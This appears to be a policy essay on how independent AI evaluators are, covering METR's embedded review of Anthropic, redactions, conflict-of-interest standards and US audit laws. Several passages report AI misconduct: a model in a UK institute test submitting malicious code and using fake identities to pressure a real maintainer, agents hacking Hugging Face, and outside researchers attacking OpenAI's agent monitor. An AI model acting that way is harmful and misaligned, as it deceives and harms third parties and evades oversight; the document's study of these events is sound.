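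In October, METR published a shorter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which states that Anthropic could have blocked it or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. An unused veto can still matter, because an evaluator may soften a draft to avoid one. But METR's record of published criticism makes it hard to argue that these terms silenced it.

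Commercial evaluators usually work for whoever hires them. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, who may be buyers with good reason to want an honest answer. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and skip questions such as how often a model writes insecure code. This may be because some of these tests began as marketing for new models.

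### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department. Neither depends on fees or donations, and a developer can't dismiss their directors. But both test unreleased models by voluntary agreement, so a developer could refuse. A White House official told Curi that the people at the leading developers "are not 12-year-olds," and the White House wants the industry to find ways to police itself.

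Governments also have a stake in AI's success. In February 2025, the British government used the same press release to rename its institute and to announce an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A government that has bought a model, or hopes the developer will invest in the country, may not welcome news that the model is unsafe.

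In June 2025, the Commerce Department directed CAISI to evaluate American and foreign AI systems, and also to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. That September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones. The finding may well have been right, but CAISI is part of a department that had an interest in that result, because its job is to promote American business.

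Government evaluators also have staff ties to AI developers. Several of the British institute's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser.

Most governments can't run such tests themselves. Adan and colleagues studied the three joint testing exercises that an international network of ten government institutes has published. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. A country that contributes tasks and translations but can't run the models can't check the resulting findings.

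### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Rivals and the public would need a way to confirm that a company had slowed down, so Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also endorsed giving evaluators this kind of access.

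Amodei compared Anthropic's arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Doing so would probably hurt Anthropic's reputation, but a bank has no power to dismiss its supervisors.

The argument over publishing began at once. Amodei promised evaluators the right to publish, but Anthropic kept the right to redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. It could not redact a finding merely for being unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in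 terms of safety". The law professor Lilian Edwards expected commercial and political motives to decide what the company removed. The "proprietary" category could cover almost everything informative about how a company trains its models.

Chiodo also sees a danger in daily contact with staff. Evaluators get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and make friends they would rather not criticize. Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo insists that evaluators need access to people above all, because even a million documents are useless without someone to explain them.

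On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team had six members, with company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic can redact METR's risk analysis but cannot veto its publication.

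Anthropic also named as evaluators SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had been hacked by OpenAI's agents earlier in the year. Anthropic wrote that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture meets that standard less clearly than METR does. In December 2025, Accenture announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's models. A consultancy that sells services built on a developer's products has a reason to want that developer to prosper, even if it owns no shares.

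OpenAI appears to have published less about its plans. In an earlier, smaller exercise at OpenAI, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but that METR hasn't verified this.

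The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, wrote the voluntary standard AEF-1. In November it also published an open letter on the conditions embedded evaluators need. METR had already shown by then how the publishing terms worked in practice.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research. This matters for safety because AI that accelerates its own development could leave people too little time to find and fix problems.

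Anthropic invited METR in, and the work began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. Over eleven weeks, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. According to METR's description in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data it could access included training methods, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR called this access unprecedented. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

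The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
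| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no great surprise |

At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. The figure was lower when METR included other developers, and METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. All these figures come from well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work.

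METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, but called this very uncertain. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". According to Chan and Huamani, METR found no bottleneck to progress, such as a shortage of data or computing power.

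When METR assessed AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could state that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions and published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

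Anthropic's reason is plausible. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could make the danger worse. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. Some of METR's public analyses showed hardly any acceleration, so its confidence in a figure near two seems to rest partly on redacted evidence that nobody else can examine. METR added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, which makes a second opinion more valuable.

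Six weeks earlier, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can reach their own view. Otherwise, she argued, nobody can distinguish a tough evaluator from an overly friendly one. She accepted that companies would need some redactions. Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material.

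METR's access exposed a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it had told the public. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. As with the blood tests in North Carolina, someone had to compare the internal record with the published one to find the discrepancy.

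In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

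METR also disclosed three facts about the process, which Bot Mutiny summarizes:

- Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion.
- One member of the METR team had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.
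- METR's willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The dropped check may be the most serious of these. When Anthropic redacts a figure, METR still knows it and can account for it. Here no outsider found out the answer, although the public might particularly want the balance between safety and capabilities verified.

The assessment also wasn't a full test of whether a developer will tolerate bad news. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a finding that it was improving its models twice as fast as before is a warning about risk but also makes the company more attractive to investors.

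### Do companies act on outside findings?

An honest evaluation does little good if the developer ignores it. Harvard's Belfer Center examined this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings and looked for a public response to each:

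| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by developers' own safety policies | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met set criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific, proportionate company response on the public record | 154 (86%) |

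A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and credited the outside finding. By that standard, companies responded to 25 of the 179. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The standard is strict, so the 154 cases behind the 86% may include faults that a developer fixed quietly or without naming the people who found them. The study relied on public documents and can't separate those cases from real neglect, but it does show that an outsider usually can't find out whether a warning led to anything. OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring system are a milder example of the same problem, since the company reports making them but METR hasn't checked.

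The study recommends formal duties to respond, repair and follow up, drawing on oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. This is consistent with Casper's earlier argument that evaluators need deeper access to models.

### Shared funders, staff and outlook

Critics also doubt that evaluators are independent enough to give developers an unwelcome answer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for instance, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a grant-making charity, and now runs Guidelight, one of the Forum's members. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to map these connections and invites corrections, so individual links need checking.

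Much of the money comes from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members give priority to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Epoch AI created the capability index that Anthropic adapted and METR used. Its *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large funder with roots in the movement. Coefficient Giving's main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That would reduce the personal gain, but Bak-Coleman thinks the public would still have reason to doubt the evaluators' independence.

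Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are personal. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

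METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have built frontier models are well placed to judge them. This is a fair point about expertise and it explains the ties, but the ties still exist.

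METR's own policy has a sensible test for conflicts of interest. Staff should write down every detail of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. METR seems to have applied this test to the colleague with the job offer. Bak-Coleman thinks the whole network of funders would fail it.

The critics disagree about how evaluators are biased. Some in Washington distrust evaluators linked to effective altruism, presumably because they expect those evaluators to exaggerate catastrophic risks. Gyges expects them to be lenient with Anthropic. Both could be partly right if evaluators and developers worry about the same few dangers. But neither offers evidence that a particular METR finding was wrong, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are evidence against the claim that it simply does what the company wants.

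### When the evaluator makes the mistake

Evaluators can also cause harm. During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project, submitting malicious code and using fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute says its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), says the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off during the test.

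The maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Anthropic was responsible for the model's conduct, and the institute for the conditions that let the model reach a stranger. Both have published their own investigations, and both have an interest in how people divide the blame.

Outside attackers targeted METR twice in early 2026. In March, somebody stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An initial scan of its own tests found no evidence that an AI agent had attacked a third party. METR published all this itself, and outsiders have to take its word for the scan. Security matters more as METR gains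 access, because an evaluator that holds the secrets of several rival developers is a better target for thieves than one that tests only public models.

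## What independence do current standards and laws demand of AI evaluators?

METR and other outside evaluators still work mostly under rules they wrote for themselves or negotiated with developers. Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but the main requirements won't apply until 2028 and 2029. A federal bill would require more than either state does, but it is still in committee.

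### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

AEF-1, the Forum's voluntary standard, sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations and includes a checklist for the evaluator to complete. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes the main clauses on independence and argues that they are full of loopholes.

The standard is stricter about control than about conflicts of interest. Under clause 2.2, the company that provides the AI system must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A developer's subsidiary would fail that test. Clause 2.4 requires only that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This includes disclosing any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the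 developer or a direct competitor.

As written, clause 2.4 appears to allow an evaluator to answer "yes" to that last question, since it has disclosed the conflict. Allowing disclosed conflicts is practical in a small field where many experts have worked for the same few companies. But readers must then decide how much to discount a finding, with little information to guide them.

### Gaps in AEF-1

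Bak-Coleman illustrates the loopholes with a story about a brother and sister who found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organization funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that a critical report would lose him the job and future invitations to evaluate, so he writes a favourable one and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says that no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

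The general duty in clause 2.4 would plainly cover a job offer from the company under evaluation, but it relies on evaluators to recognize their own conflicts. Most of the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment attributed the bias to others. One purpose of a checklist is to make people consider questions they would rather avoid.

The question about jobs covers only people who hold both at the same time. It misses an evaluator who left the developer last month, recently finished consulting for it, or has an offer from it. Bak-Coleman gives a real example of each:

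- During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one team member was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.
- A researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and contributed to the system card, OpenAI's own safety report, for its model GPT-4o. The same person later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce, an outside evaluator.

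METR's "No" was accurate, and METR disclosed the job talks elsewhere in the same report, so the case shows a gap in the standard more than concealment by METR. The other two examples are better evidence that the gap matters in practice, though neither shows that the earlier work changed a finding. The GPT-4o case is the most awkward because the researcher had contributed to the developer's own account of the model.

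AEF-1 could close this gap in a couple of lines by adding a look-back period for competing interests and a question about job offers. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and Bak-Coleman says that every conflict-of-interest policy they have read has some look-back period.

Clause 2.2 mentions only the company whose system is under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaching it. For example, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow Goodfire to continue as an assessor. The public announcements don't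 show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Ties to a developer's competitor could make an evaluator too harsh, whereas the usual worry is leniency. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI evaluator could similarly exclude staff with ties to a competitor from the final judgement.

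Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, such as those of the brother in the story, whose sister owns shares in the company he is evaluating. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address a developer's power to decline to invite an evaluator back. That seems right, since a standard for evaluators does not bind developers. METR has acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticizes redactions. Bak-Coleman also objects that donors to evaluators may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This matters for an evaluator like METR, which relies on donations to avoid taking developers' money.

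Bak-Coleman wrote the second post after people involved in the project responded to the first article, on the Forum's funders and staff, by pointing to AEF-1 as their guidelines on independence. Bak-Coleman found that about a third of AEF-1's 39 references cite its own authors' work and that it does not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. An evaluator with conflicts of interest could satisfy AEF-1 through its loopholes, but that doesn't establish Bak-Coleman's stronger claim that the evaluations done so far are "clearly captured".

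### The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It came out on 18 September, six days after Dario Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic. More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Several signatories run organizations that evaluate AI, so they stand to benefit from the access and funding they are asking for.

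The letter sets five minimum conditions. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. Companies should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. They should be protected from retaliation and have the same access as the senior employees who do similar risk assessments.

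The signatories go beyond AEF-1's rule against control by the developer. They say an embedded evaluator should also have no other significant commercial business with the developer and take no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture, one of Anthropic's named evaluators, would struggle to meet the first condition because of its partnership with the company, while METR comes much closer.

The letter allows some redactions, through a time-limited process, to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. This is narrower than Anthropic's right to remove anything proprietary, but the limit depends on what counts as critical, and the letter does not specify who would settle disputes. Anthropic could easily have described its reason for redacting METR's assessment as a critical interest in intellectual property and public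 safety.

To guard against retaliation, the signatories want evaluators to have protection against lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board. These protections are sensible, but the letter does not ask companies to guarantee future access, and METR says the risk of losing access puts pressure on it.

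### Illinois: a required annual audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit their compliance with its safety requirements. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

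Those requirements leave the developer much discretion. It must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, but it sets its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could therefore get a good report, and crime laboratory accreditation has the same limitation.

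The Act prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not tie the payment to the results. The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would surely count, but it is less clear whether selling services built on the developer's models would.

The audit provisions don't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. Even Gujarat's old system, which produced many false pollution reports, made factories change auditors after three years. The Illinois Act does make conflicts of interest harder to hide by requiring the audit report to name the people who worked on it and disclose any conflicts they have.

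Auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to see all material reasonably necessary for their work, including the full versions of documents that the developer has published with redactions. This is an improvement on having access only at the developer's invitation. The developer may still require auditors to read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copying. These rules protect secrets, but they also make it harder for an auditor to check an earlier conclusion or defend it later.

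The developer also controls the public version of the report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact trade secrets, for example, or anything it needs to remove for cybersecurity or public safety, and it may withhold the same kinds of information if those officials ask to see the report. The developer must explain the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR itself could at least say whether its findings depended on redacted material.

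An audit could still have consequences, because a report that identifies a broken commitment would be useful evidence for the attorney general. According to Carahsoft, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for each later one.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after the state Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August, according to the action history in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It is Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. Accounts of whether the bill became law conflict, but its author confirmed the signing in a press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, would have created a state commission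 to oversee AI standards. Lawmakers dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency.

By 2028, that agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. The criteria must address conflicts of interest and require the agency to consider whether an applicant's operations or management depend in any way on the companies it assesses. A company may pay its IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

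California's SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO, but an audit may help a company in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit to a recognized standard took place is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Connecticut's pilot scheme offers a similar incentive to companies that pass an evaluation. The California wording is oddly generous because it makes having an audit relevant without mentioning whether the company did well, though a court could presumably consider the findings too.

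The companies may also help shape the criteria. The Government Operations Agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they also have an interest in what their future examiners must do. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but SB 813 does not require it to publish its findings about a particular company.

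The governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, which has the most detailed rules on staff ties. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit must register with the state. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must follow these rules, among others:

- Someone working on an audit may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company during it.
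- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a system it helped to design.
- An auditor may not take a client if it has a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count on its own.

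These rules address most of the gaps Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1's question about employment. If METR's assessment of Anthropic had been a covered audit, the team member who was discussing a job would have had to end those discussions or leave the team. AB 1405 also lets the public report misconduct and bars auditors from punishing employees who report it.

But the rules have gaps. An employee from an unrelated part of the company can join the auditor and start work on the company's audit the next day. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law dropped that restriction. An auditor can therefore begin discussing a job with the company right after signing the report, which gives anyone who wants one a reason to please the company during the audit.

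Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead of these. Accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest, but the exemption means two people auditing the same company may work under different rules.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so many voluntary tests of a model's abilities probably fall outside it. The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law does not require publication. It also does not give the auditor a right of access to information or systems, though the report must describe any important gaps in what the auditor could see. The main sanction is removal from the register, after notice and a chance to correct the problem.

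### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would require two levels of outside review. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit under rules almost identical to those in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess their safety continuously. This second requirement would apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

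An IVO's task would be much broader than checking compliance, because it would have to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO could therefore criticize a weak framework, which an Illinois auditor has less scope to do. But the task would also require far more judgement, which leaves room for bias towards the client. In Murrie's experiment, the gap between the two sides was larger on the test that relied more on the examiner's opinion.

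The bill tries to counter this through licensing. An applicant would have to show independence from the whole AI industry, so ties to a client's competitors would matter too. It would also have to report where its money comes from and review its own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The government could revoke an IVO's licence if the organisation lost its independence, or if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. In the second case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

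That last rule gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems, which few existing arrangements do. But the threat of lawsuits would be weak, because the bill protects licensed IVOs from liability for catastrophes involving the models they assess, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

The developer would also no longer see the findings first, because the IVO would report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, at least every six months. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

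The developer would have to tell the IVO within 14 days what it had done or planned to do about each correction recommended in the report. The IVO would then have a week to say whether that was enough, and its opinion would go to the government. The Belfer Center found no specific public response to most of the significant risks that outside evaluators had reported. The bill would put the developer's response on record with the government, though the public might not see it.

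The public would get a redacted version of each IVO report. Officials could see the full text, and the Under Secretary could review any redaction that the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought too broad. Neither Illinois's audit provisions nor the Forum's letter provides for this kind of review. However, the Under Secretary would work for the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. As an outside check, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent IVOs are from the AI industry.

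If passed, the federal bill would override some state requirements. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, names Illinois's SB 315 as one of the laws that the bill's override clause targets. California's rules for auditors might survive, because the clause concerns obligations that states impose on developers. For the largest companies, the federal law would replace Illinois's audit with a more demanding review. The danger is that Congress will weaken the federal rules before passing them and still override the states.

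None of this is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act has been pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the models that pose the most serious risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the Code should document external evaluations in their reports on each model, along with their own analysis of risks and safeguards, protect whistleblowers, and keep detailed safety records for at least ten years.

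Documentation lets a regulator see whether outsiders tested a model and ask what they found. But when the developer writes the document, the developer decides how to summarize the outsiders' work, so the regulator needs the evaluator's own report to judge whether the summary is fair.

### Which kinds of independence remain unprotected?

The table compares the Forum's conditions with the American laws and the federal bill.

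| Kind of independence | AI Evaluator Forum (AEF-1 and letter) | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Developer may not control the evaluator | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Agency considers whether an IVO depends on the company | IVO must be independent of the AI industry |
| Budget | No financial control by the developer; no pay tied to findings | Developer may pay, but not according to results | Company may pay, but an IVO's fee may not depend on results | Audit fees as in Illinois; IVOs must report their funding |
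| Choice of examiner | Developer chooses; letter asks for several evaluators | Developer chooses | Company chooses | Developer chooses, from licensed IVOs if it is very large |
| Access to material | Letter asks for the access of senior risk staff | Right to necessary material, with limits on notes and copies | No right of access; auditor must report gaps | Right to necessary material, staff and systems |
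| Staff ties | Disclosure, including of simultaneous jobs | Disclosure in the audit report | No job talks during an audit; some former employees excluded for 12 months | IVO must review its staff and leaders for conflicts |
| Control over publication | Letter asks for editorial control and limited redactions | Developer publishes a redacted report | No duty to publish findings | Government gets the full IVO report; public gets a redacted one |

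None of these standards or laws stops the developer from choosing its own evaluator. Registration and licensing can keep out the worst candidates, but the developer may still pick the most agreeable of those who qualify.

A developer's ability to change evaluators also weakens the financial rules. Illinois, California and the Forum all reject payments that depend on an audit's result, but a developer can follow that rule by paying the full fee for a critical report, then hire someone else the next year. The Forum comes closest to addressing this by calling for funding that continues after an unwelcome finding, but its recommendation is not binding.

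California restricts some auditors who have just left a company and bans job talks during the audit, but no rule in the table prevents an auditor from joining the company soon afterwards. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, its licensing regulations could add a waiting period.

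## Where does the forensic comparison hold, and where does it fail?

People who write about AI evaluation rarely mention crime laboratories. Kalkar and colleagues discuss them in their November 2026 paper on independent verification organizations (IVOs), but only for a few sentences at a time. They borrow proficiency tests, safeguards against bias, and reviews of whether a method works.

Kalkar and colleagues want the designers of IVOs to expect bias and plan for it, rather than assume that "organizational separation or professional credentials are sufficient protection". They also call for research on how irrelevant context and conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators, so it seems nobody has yet run an equivalent of the fingerprint experiments on those evaluators.

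Kalkar and colleagues also want AI evaluators to take proficiency tests, blind where feasible. An accredited outside body would run the tests, whereas Houston's laboratory sets and grades its own. Finally, they borrow the "scientific foundation review", which examines what evidence supports a forensic method and under what conditions it works. They want similar scrutiny of AI evaluation methods, and want evaluators to admit when no reliable method exists for a question.

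They do not discuss taking laboratories away from the police, and no other author appears to have applied that reform to AI evaluators. Two works come close, but both concern AI as a tool of the courts rather than who should control an AI evaluator. In *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024), researchers in law, statistics and computer science urged the US government to require adequate testing, some of it independent, of AI used in criminal justice. The paper covers predictive tools and expressly excludes large language models. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* proposes a way for defence lawyers to test software that produces evidence against their clients.

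### What carries over

Dependence on an interested party is the strongest parallel. Researchers who rely on a company's computers and models feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access, even if nobody censors them, according to work that Adan and colleagues cite. England's private laboratories depended on the police in much the same way.

Outsiders also have trouble learning what went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed hacking incidents involving their models, and Meta followed. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), the nonprofit Fathom argued that the public knew only because the companies had chosen to disclose the incidents, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. Fathom drafts model laws for IVOs, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also leaves out the victims, who might have noticed a break-in themselves, though each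 would see only its own case. Colorado's laboratory managers likewise knew in 2018 that Missy Woods had deleted data, years before defendants did.

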